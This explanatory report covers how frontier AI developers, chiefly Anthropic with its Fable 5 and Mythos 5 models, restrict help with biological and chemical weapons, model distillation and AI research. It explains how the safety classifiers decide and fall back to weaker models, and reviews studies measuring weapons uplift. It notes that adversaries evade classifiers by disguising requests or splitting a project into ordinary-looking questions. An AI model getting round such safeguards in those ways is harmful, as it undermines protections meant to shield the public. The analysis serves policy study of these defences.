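# Restrictions on frontier AI models to prevent weapons uplift and the acceleration of authoritarian AI research

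## What developers restrict, and the form of their argument

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In late 2026 the leading ones are large language models (LLMs), which are trained mostly on text and can write, program, analyze data and work on a single task for hours or days. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the newest public model from the US developer Anthropic with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's model scores highest on most of the tests, and Gemini scores highest on one, which covers business workflows.

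Frontier AI developers block or weaken some of the help their models could give. They argue mainly that this help could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or speed up AI development by laboratories under authoritarian governments or without adequate safeguards. Critics answer that the restrictions stop too much legitimate work and protect the developers' market position.

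Much of the disputed help is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and the requests often look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two medical examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that capable adversaries know about this overlap and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

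### Three kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is a rule in the terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from designing, producing, acquiring or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from modifying a biological or chemical agent to make it more lethal or harder to treat. It also forbids distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, without Anthropic's permission. Such rules mostly depend on the user's purpose, so the ban on weapons does not hinder a vaccine researcher. However, they constrain only people who obey them or whom the company catches. Anthropic's penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account.

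A technical safeguard acts on each request in real time. It has to rely on the request's content because the user's purpose is usually hidden, so it blocks some work that the rules allow. Anthropic acknowledges this in the policy by telling users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. But a safeguard also works on people who ignore the rules. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using its Claude models to develop competing ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a technical report published with the models, Anthropic argues that automatic enforcement avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms.

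The third kind of restriction limits who has access. A developer can keep a model out of certain countries, or give it only to users it has vetted. The second arrangement, called verified access, usually removes or relaxes some safeguards, so it again raises the question of the user's purpose, which an automatic check cannot settle. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

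### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic used all three kinds together on 9 June 2026, when it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) but lifts some of those safeguards, and Anthropic first released it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software. The launch announcement described new safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. The system card added a fourth area, frontier LLM development (building leading language models). This report does not cover cybersecurity, which has its own evidence and its own balance between attackers and defenders. In December 2026, the safeguards in the other three areas were as follows, according to the system card, the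 launch announcement and a current Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Area | What triggers the safeguard | Anthropic's stated reason | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Much dual-use work, such as virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design | Significant help to people developing weapons | A less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers |
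| Distillation | Signs of large-scale copying, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Spread of near-frontier capability to developers who may release it without safeguards | For attempts to extract reasoning, no model answers |
| Frontier LLM development | A narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure and chip design | Faster progress by developers who may lack matching safeguards | Claude Opus 5 answers |

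Anthropic added the biology and chemistry safeguard to an older, much narrower one that blocks a small selection of weapons questions. It said it did so because it was concerned that well-resourced actors would seek help with highly risky biological research, and because models were becoming more able to do real scientific work. Fable 5 has no new safeguard specifically for radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main framework for catastrophic risk, cover chemical and biological weapons, while a second framework assesses all four CBRN categories.

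Anthropic revised the safeguard on frontier LLM development on 11 June. A day later it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers because a US export control directive required it to cut off foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). By 1 July, Fable 5 was available again worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguard in early August. It released version 5.1 of both models on 1 September (Anthropic, 2026, *System Card*) and version 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), keeping the design of one model in two forms. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic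 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Fable 5.2 remains the current public version.

### What happens to a flagged request

These safeguards rely on classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and outputs and determine whether a safeguard applies. To make one for biology, Anthropic writes rules about which content is in scope, prepares training examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on them. It then tests whether the classifier flags content that is out of scope or misses content that is in scope. Some checks run in stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cybersecurity check on Opus 5, in which a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the text.

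Suppose a pharmacologist using Fable 5.2 in the Claude app asks for help designing a drug molecule. Classifiers check everything the model reads, including the message, attached files, stored memory and web search results, so a document can cause a block even if the typed question would not. The biology classifier covers drug design, and it flags the request. The app then runs the same request on Opus 5, a switch called the fallback. The pharmacologist sees a notice that the model has changed, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus 5 until the user switches back. Switching back may fail because the original question is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing the message first. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

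The same question can arrive through the programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. By default, the question is blocked and no other model answers it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the process. The software receives a successful response instead of an error message. If the classifier fired before the model had written anything, the response has no content, but it gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and "bio" as the category. The software's developer can have the API retry the request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, name up to three substitutes, or write their own retry code. With a fallback in place, the response records which model declined and which one answered, and for about an hour afterward, requests in that conversation can go straight to the substitute. Anthropic charges for biology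 refusals even when they contain no output, to make large-scale attempts at circumvention more expensive.

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes a classifier block from a refusal by the model itself, although software receives both as a refusal. The model declines because it was trained to, whereas a classifier is separate from the model, so the company can retrain it or switch it off for a vetted customer without changing the model. The same weights can therefore serve as both Fable and Mythos. Falling back to another model protects against misuse only if that model lacks the dangerous ability, and Anthropic says Opus 5 is less skilled in biology than Fable.

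A blocked or redirected request can be called a false positive because it was harmless or because it fell outside the classifier's intended scope. The pharmacologist's request was a false positive only in the first sense, since Anthropic deliberately put dual-use drug design in scope. A safeguard can therefore have a low rate of false positives in the second sense and still block a lot of legitimate work.

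### The argument in five premises

Taken together, the reasons that Anthropic gives amount to an argument with five premises:

1. The model gives help that is not available elsewhere.
2. Someone would use that help to cause harm.
3. Restriction denies them the help.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the cost to legitimate users, and no narrower measure would do.
5. The restricting party can be trusted to draw the line.

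The conclusion depends on all of the premises. If some are false, it fails entirely, while others affect only how much restriction it supports. For example, if a narrower measure would be enough, a developer still has reason to restrict, but less.

The first premise concerns uplift, which is how much more harm a person or group could cause with a model than without it. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift, even if the text is alarming. Because people could also use other AI models, a restriction can lose its justification within months if those models catch up, even if the restricted model hasn't changed. Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons, based on trials with human participants and automated tests.

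For the second premise, Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. This is evidence of motive and organization, but it does not show that any of these programs has tried to use Claude. Anthropic has stronger evidence on distillation, since it says in the launch announcement that it has already identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries.

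States are also the adversaries whom restriction is least likely to stop, which puts the second and third premises in tension. Anthropic admits that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted biological abilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights, though it does not currently believe such states are prioritizing this. A classifier gives no protection if the weights are stolen, or anywhere it is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's weapons classifiers did not cover its human feedback platforms, where people converse with models to help improve them. About 50,000 people had access. The lapse does not show whether any of them sought help with a weapon, but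 it does show that the third premise depends on where a safeguard runs as much as on how well it detects misuse.

The fourth premise combines a weighing of drawbacks with a claim about alternatives. Anthropic said at launch that under 5 percent of sessions involved any fallback. That figure is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so it is a poor measure of how much the restrictions hinder biologists. Anthropic compared releasing the model with a very broad classifier to holding it back for weeks or months while building a better classifier. Broad blocking looks reasonable compared with that delay, but the comparison does not justify keeping the broad classifier once a better one exists.

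The fifth premise concerns the company more than the model. Anthropic writes the classifier's rules, chooses who gets an exemption, sells the product and competes with some of the people it blocks. This conflict of interest is clearest in the safeguard on frontier LLM development. The system card presents the safeguard as a precaution against a faster race, while the API documentation describes the same category as help with developing competing models, which the commercial terms restrict. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the motive may be partly competitive but considers it legitimate. The review objects much more to the safeguard's first version, which gave users weaker help without telling them and which Anthropic withdrew within 48 hours.

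### Two meanings of harm

"Harm" in the second premise means something different for weapons than for AI research. With weapons, the harm is an attack that someone intends and the law already forbids, and the model contributes knowledge or practical guidance. An engineer who asks for help with distributed training usually intends no injury and breaks no law. The harm Anthropic fears from AI research comes later, through other people's decisions, if a rival developer sooner builds a system as dangerous as Anthropic's own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", as the system card puts it. Anthropic says in the card that it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

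This changes what developers must show for each premise. A competent rival could do most of the research without help, so the help that is "not available elsewhere" is mainly time saved. The rival doesn't need to intend harm, only to have inadequate safeguards. Partial success counts for more, because the restriction aims only to delay the rival by some months, whereas a weapons safeguard has failed against a determined group that gets around it. The argument also depends more on trust in the developer imposing the restriction, since it is blocking its own competitors.

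The concern about authoritarian governments is a separate one, about who leads in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief executive that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he would presumably say the same of a state that built its systems carefully. Among Fable's safeguards, the one against distillation addresses this concern most directly. Anthropic's stated reason for the classifier on frontier LLM development is about other AI developers in general, and the classifier responds to the task, so an engineer in California and one working for an authoritarian state get the same fallback.

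## What uplift means and how it is measured

Any measure of uplift needs a baseline, meaning the tools and help that the same people would have without the model. If P(M) is the chance of success with the model and P(B) is the chance with the baseline alone, uplift can be measured as the difference, P(M) − P(B), or the ratio, P(M) ÷ P(B). A rise from one in a million to three in a million triples the chance of success but adds only two successes per million attempts, while a rise from 30 to 50 percent multiplies the chance by only about 1.7 but adds one success for every five attempts. Many studies report the ratio, but the expected harm a model adds depends on the difference, how many people try, and how much damage a success would do.

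### Baselines, users and benchmark scores

Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline, as a trial in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 percent. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, an uplift of 1.70 times. For someone who already has Sonnet 4, the uplift from Opus 4 is therefore only about 1.5 times. Opus 4 might add nothing for someone who could hire a specialist, but the trial had no such group.

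Some developers now use another AI model as the baseline. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices planned a biological weapons project with Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten did so with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The groups were too small for firm conclusions and nobody did any laboratory work, but the design suits the question Reflection faced of whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. However, if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can find a small uplift while the total keeps growing. Anthropic therefore assesses both the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if all developers had similar models and practices.

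Uplift depends as much on the user as on the baseline. A novice lacks most of what a weapon requires, so a model could add a great deal, but the novice may not be able to use the help. A trained scientist mainly saves time and gets help in neighboring fields. A state program can hire specialists and might well succeed without AI. If its chance of success is already 80 percent, no model can raise that by a factor of more than 1.25, although the program could finish sooner or with fewer people.

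Uplift is also different from what a model knows and from its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems, often with images. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on it, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The human average is low partly because the test is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could not consult colleagues or language models, and had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. The model's score shows that it knows a lot of virology, but doesn't measure how much better a person would do in a laboratory with its help.

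The test is also unreliable for comparing models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. The test therefore can't establish whether Opus 5, the fallback for biology, gives less uplift than Fable.

### Why developers concentrate on biology

Making and using any CBRN weapon takes many steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps were independent, the overall chance of success would be the product of the chances of success at each step. A model that raised the chances at two steps from 20 to 60 percent would multiply the overall chance by nine. But the overall chance can't exceed the chance at the hardest step. If that step is nearly impossible and the model doesn't help with it, the difference P(M) − P(B) stays close to zero, however large the ratio P(M)/P(B) is.

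The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes either industrial plants or theft from guarded stocks. Knowledge matters more to a state that already has the material. Access to radioactive material also limits radiological weapons, which mostly contaminate an area and are unlikely to kill as many people as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons could. Much of the difficulty with chemical weapons is making and delivering enough, because the harm grows with the amount. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a biological attack could in principle start small. The main obstacles to such an attack are knowledge and hands-on skill, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

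Anthropic gives similar reasons for putting biological threats with pandemic potential first. It argues that AI could lower the barriers of knowledge, skill and automation, and that even a few attempts could add up to a large expected harm. It expects that chemical attacks would probably become catastrophic only as a series of smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. This ranking reflects the size of the possible harm more than how much the model helps. In tests of Mythos 5, the chemists Anthropic recruited to probe the model rated its uplift higher than the typical biologist did.

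Much of the knowledge relevant to nuclear weapons is secret, so a company cannot easily judge what its own model should withhold. Anthropic has worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and Anthropic began using it on Claude's traffic. The classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, but accuracy on prepared examples is only a rough guide to performance in use, where almost every question about nuclear technology is harmless. Little public evidence exists on nuclear uplift itself. The system card for Mythos 5, for example, has long sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear or radiological tests.

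### The thresholds

Developers define in advance how much capability would call for stronger protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain and then deploy existing weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new ones. A well-resourced team could then do the whole job, from design and testing to deployment, without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists, so the baseline for CB-2 is close to the help that a hired expert would provide.

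OpenAI draws a similar line between novices and experts. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it gives meaningful help to people with a basic relevant background in creating known biological or chemical threats. It has "Critical" capability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI measures "High" uplift against the tools available in 2021, so it does not shrink when competitors release better models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has one main CBRN threshold, which a model reaches if its help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold depends on how many people might try and how much damage they would do, whereas CB-1 and CB-2 describe only what the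 model can do for a given user.

Deciding whether a model meets such definitions takes a lot of judgment. In the planning trial with Opus 4, Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 times the internet group's result, or a score of about 70 percent. Opus 4 fell short, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still applied its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, and described the decision as precautionary. It has since treated models of similar or greater general ability the same way without repeating the trial. Mythos 5 thus counts as a CB-1 model by default, because Anthropic found no compelling evidence to the contrary.

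### The tests of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic calls the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than it was for earlier models. Most of the evidence comes from exercises in which people worked with an early version of Mythos 5 that had its refusals removed.

The exercise that pointed most strongly toward CB-2 was a defensive task. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Independent graders placed two of the three generalist teams above all three specialist teams for both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

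That would be a speedup of at least twentyfold, but the time saved is the graders' estimate, because no team worked without the model. The exercise instead compared generalists with specialists, all of whom had the model, to see whether the specialists kept their advantage. Six teams are very few for this comparison. Generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if the ranking had been random.

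Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist and three generalist teams, and the specialists did slightly better. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Together, the two rounds suggest that the model closes much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist on a planning task, though neither round involved growing a plant.

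The two trials that dealt directly with weapons were smaller or less controlled:

- **Chemistry.** Seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic describes the uplift as moderate overall, and as significant compared with the internet group, but gives no scores. The plans looked plausible on paper, but they depended on unproven physics and on increases in scale that the model could not work out.
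- **Biology.** Five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, all had access to the model. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least on acquisition and production. No plan survived close examination without critical gaps.

The biology trial had no control group working without the model, so the reported uplift is the teams' own impression. The chemistry trial's control group had three people, so one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result.

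Experts in weapons defense also worked with the models and rated their help from 0 to 4. A 0 means no help beyond a textbook or simple web search, 2 means saving an expert meaningful time, 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. Experts compare the model's help with an alternative they imagine, and they imagine it differently. For Mythos 5.1, two chemists gave a 3, a third gave a 0, and the median among biologists was 2. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

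Anthropic also ran automated tests without human users. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Anthropic attributes the lower score, a slight drop from earlier models, to shorter answers that skipped details the grading rewarded. In a test of designing genetic sequences from a small data set, Mythos 5 matched the best of 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology. It also outperformed the other Claude models at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble, a skill used in gene therapy. Anthropic intends to drop another test, on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because the results are so uninformative. The grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might.

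According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 mainly because its judgment was weak. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to accept the user's framing and sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. Its first estimates were too optimistic, and it did not account for how errors accumulate over a long project. It also presented invented numbers as confidently as sourced ones. Mythos 5.1 had most of the same weaknesses. It almost never made up references, but it occasionally misreported the findings of real papers, errors that only someone who knows the field would notice.

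Anthropic's results may overstate the danger because it could not test the designs in a laboratory, and a plan that graders rate highly can still fail there. The results may also understate the danger, because Anthropic expects that better prompting and software could reduce some of the weaknesses, and a determined group would have months to work on that instead of two days. The evidence supports Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 can help experts a good deal with planning, but it is too limited to establish which side of CB-2 the model is on. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model anyway is easier to defend than its classification.

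### The laboratory trial of novices

The best-controlled evidence comes from outside the large developers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

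The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people with the models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped, since people with access to them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. With the models, 68.8 percent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with the models also succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong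 materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory technique better by watching than by reading.

The trial was also less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its results therefore make a very large effect on novices unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its models were a year older than Mythos 5. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

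The gain for novices looks much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts also took. Yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. The novices missed some of what the models could provide because they did not ask for it or did not recognize a good answer. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found test questions online, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but those problems alone are unlikely to explain an effect that large.

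These two studies and Anthropic's planning trial used models of roughly the same generation, and all three included Opus 4. The closer the task was to physical work, the smaller the uplift.

| Study | What novices did | Success or score with models, relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times (range 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, with Opus 4 | Wrote a plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.53 times |
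| Hong and colleagues | Carried out a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times (range 0.74 to 2.62) |

The three figures measure different things, so their ratios are not comparable, but the pattern agrees with other work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It cites two earlier studies that found no significant uplift even in planning. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants, and the research organization RAND ran an exercise in which teams planned attacks with and without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and Claude 3 that had the same result. Evidence of uplift in planning thus appeared as models improved, but evidence of uplift in the laboratory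 remains more limited, partly because few studies have tested for it. The same list includes two other laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants.

Some researchers consider this kind of evidence too reassuring. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) gives examples of models' guidance and argues that models can already lead motivated users toward a biological weapon. This is a fair warning against treating a null result as proof of safety, since trial participants may be less determined than a real attacker. But the examples are evidence of what information a model can provide, which establishes uplift only if the user could not have got as far without the model.

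### Why novices and experts can get different results

A null result for novices and a positive one for experts are compatible, because using a model's advice takes skill. As an invented example, suppose a project has ten steps and the model's advice is right nine times out of ten. A user who can't recognize the errors has a 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, chance of completing all ten steps. An expert who catches nine out of ten errors fails only 1 percent of the time at each step, and has about a 90 percent chance of completing them all. The same mechanism appears in both bodies of evidence. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which answers are wrong or what to ask next, and in their trial the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them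 forward.

Experts already have the hands-on skill that the novices lacked, but they may be short of time or knowledge of a neighboring field, and a model's text can save the time or supply the knowledge. The positive results for experts also concern plans, whereas the null result for novices concerns finished laboratory work done with older models. Nobody has published a trial in which experts with and without a current model carry out comparable laboratory work. The case for large uplift to experts is therefore plausible but much less rigorously tested than the case against large uplift to novices.

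Most participants in the Active Site trial were undergraduates, and about four in five studied science or engineering, so they were close to the people CB-1 describes. The trial is the best of that group, and it found no significant uplift on its main measure, yet Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1. It treats them as still below CB-2, although the more worrying recent evidence is about experts. Anthropic applies CB-1 as a precaution because no one has ruled out uplift for this group, but it requires strong evidence before declaring that a model can replace a leading specialist. The null result for novices does little to weaken the case for Fable 5's broad biology safeguard, which is aimed at skilled and well-resourced users. It counts more against the older, narrower classifiers, which are aimed at novices.

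### Who might use the help

Uplift causes harm only if someone wants to use it. The US Intelligence Community judged in its 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive programs, which suggests that some states would. This evidence is relevant to CB-2 and the broad biology safeguard because a state can afford the team that CB-2 describes. But these programs exist without any help from AI, so a model would make them faster and broader. The evidence for small groups is historical, and Anthropic acknowledges that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have caused limited casualties with them. The case for guarding against such attacks rests on how large a disaster could be.

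Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It covers accounts that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists and several with links to state institutions. In one, a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available covert access to AI models. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting a dangerous animal virus to mammals. The classifiers had confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In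 a third, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system.

These cases show that scientists at institutions of concern want US models and will hide their identities to get them. Anthropic expressly does not claim that any of them intended to build a weapon, and the cases don't show it. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos. Outsiders can't check the company's interpretation because it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. The company also has an interest in showing that its safeguards are needed.

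The intent is much clearer with conventional weapons. The same publication describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, test-fired a rocket, and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. People who build weapons do use AI models when the models are useful to them, so it is reasonable to expect the same in biology if the uplift is real.

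But biology may never offer such a clear case. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in a program like that could honestly describe the purpose of a request to Claude and still be wrong about it.

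## Why safeguards block harmless biology questions

Anthropic says it blocks biology questions broadly because the same answer can serve harmless or harmful purposes, and a classifier can't determine who will use it or why. The company adds that skilled adversaries disguise what they are doing, and that a broad classifier allowed it to release Fable 5 sooner.

### What a request cannot show

Live vaccines are the clearest example, because making them requires growing the pathogen. A vaccine team and a weapons team can ask the same question in the same words and use the same answer, so no one could tell from the question alone which team was asking. The captopril research is a little easier to recognize as harmless. Someone who could see the whole project would know that the venom research was leading to a blood pressure drug, but they would still have to believe the researchers' account of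 it.

Anthropic argues that an ability that helps to design a gene therapy could also help to design a dangerous virus. At launch, it added an example from its own tests. Many gene therapies use adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into cells. Designers modify the virus's outer shell, which is useless if it doesn't assemble. Anthropic asked its models to predict which of a set of unpublished shell designs, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, would assemble. Each model had the sequence of the original shell, up to 24 hours of computing time, no internet access and one chance to submit. Anthropic had not trained Mythos 5 for the task, but the model made better predictions than ESM-2, a specialized model of protein sequences, even when it relied on reasoning alone.

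The result illustrates dual use well, but it is a weaker reason to send Fable's users to another Claude model, because every Claude model that Anthropic tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward also beat ESM-2, according to the system card. These include Opus 4.8, which answered Fable's flagged requests at launch. Mythos 5 stood out mainly when the models received training data from a different type of the virus. The data misled the older models, while Mythos 5's results held steady, which Anthropic takes as a sign of better scientific judgment. Anthropic also notes that assembly is the simplest property of the shell to predict, so success on this test is necessary but not sufficient for harder design work.

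Adversaries can also exploit the overlap, as in the grant application that presented a military institute's research as civilian. Even in hindsight, people describe such cases differently. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, has a headline about misuse that "could have supported" biological weapons. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than Anthropic, which did not claim that any of the scientists in these cases meant to build a weapon. A classifier has to decide before the user gets an answer, without the benefit of hindsight.

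If a classifier blocked only requests that mention something obviously dangerous, a skilled group could leave out the dangerous part or split the project into questions that each look ordinary. A broad classifier stops many of these ordinary-looking questions. This is the main security argument for broad classifiers, and it explains why Anthropic was no longer certain that its older, narrower one was enough.

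Anthropic also says in the system card that it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision so that it could launch Fable sooner. It released the narrower biology classifier about two months after the launch. Without the launch, that might have taken longer, because Anthropic uses retained traffic to find false positives. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, which had been the company's most capable public model, so the launch took nothing away from them.

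### Rules, examples and a safety margin

Anthropic calls the written rules used to train the classifier a constitution. A vague rule leads to vague training examples, which cause the classifier to misclassify questions. For example, a hypothetical rule covering "work with viruses" would include a nurse's question about flu shots unless another rule exempted it.

Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. It intends to block the first two groups. It also blocks some very likely harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, because classifiers make mistakes and a boundary set exactly at the edge of dual-use work would let some dual-use requests through. A wider boundary catches most of these but also blocks questions that are only close to dual use. At launch, the margin was so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost all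 biology questions.

Classifiers typically score each request, and the safeguard applies to those that score above a chosen cutoff. A developer can block fewer harmless requests by raising the cutoff or by making the classifier more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a low cutoff catches 95 percent of dangerous requests but also blocks half of the harmless ones. Raising the cutoff until it blocks only 7.5 percent of harmless requests might reduce the share of dangerous requests caught to 80 percent. With better training examples, harmless requests could score lower while dangerous ones kept their scores, so the original cutoff would block fewer harmless requests and still catch 95 percent of the dangerous ones. A drop in false positives can therefore occur with or without a loss of protection.

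### The revision of August 2026

Anthropic says it made the classifier more accurate. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution to specify which harmless uses are exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, created new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, it reported that in its own tests the change had reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85 percent.

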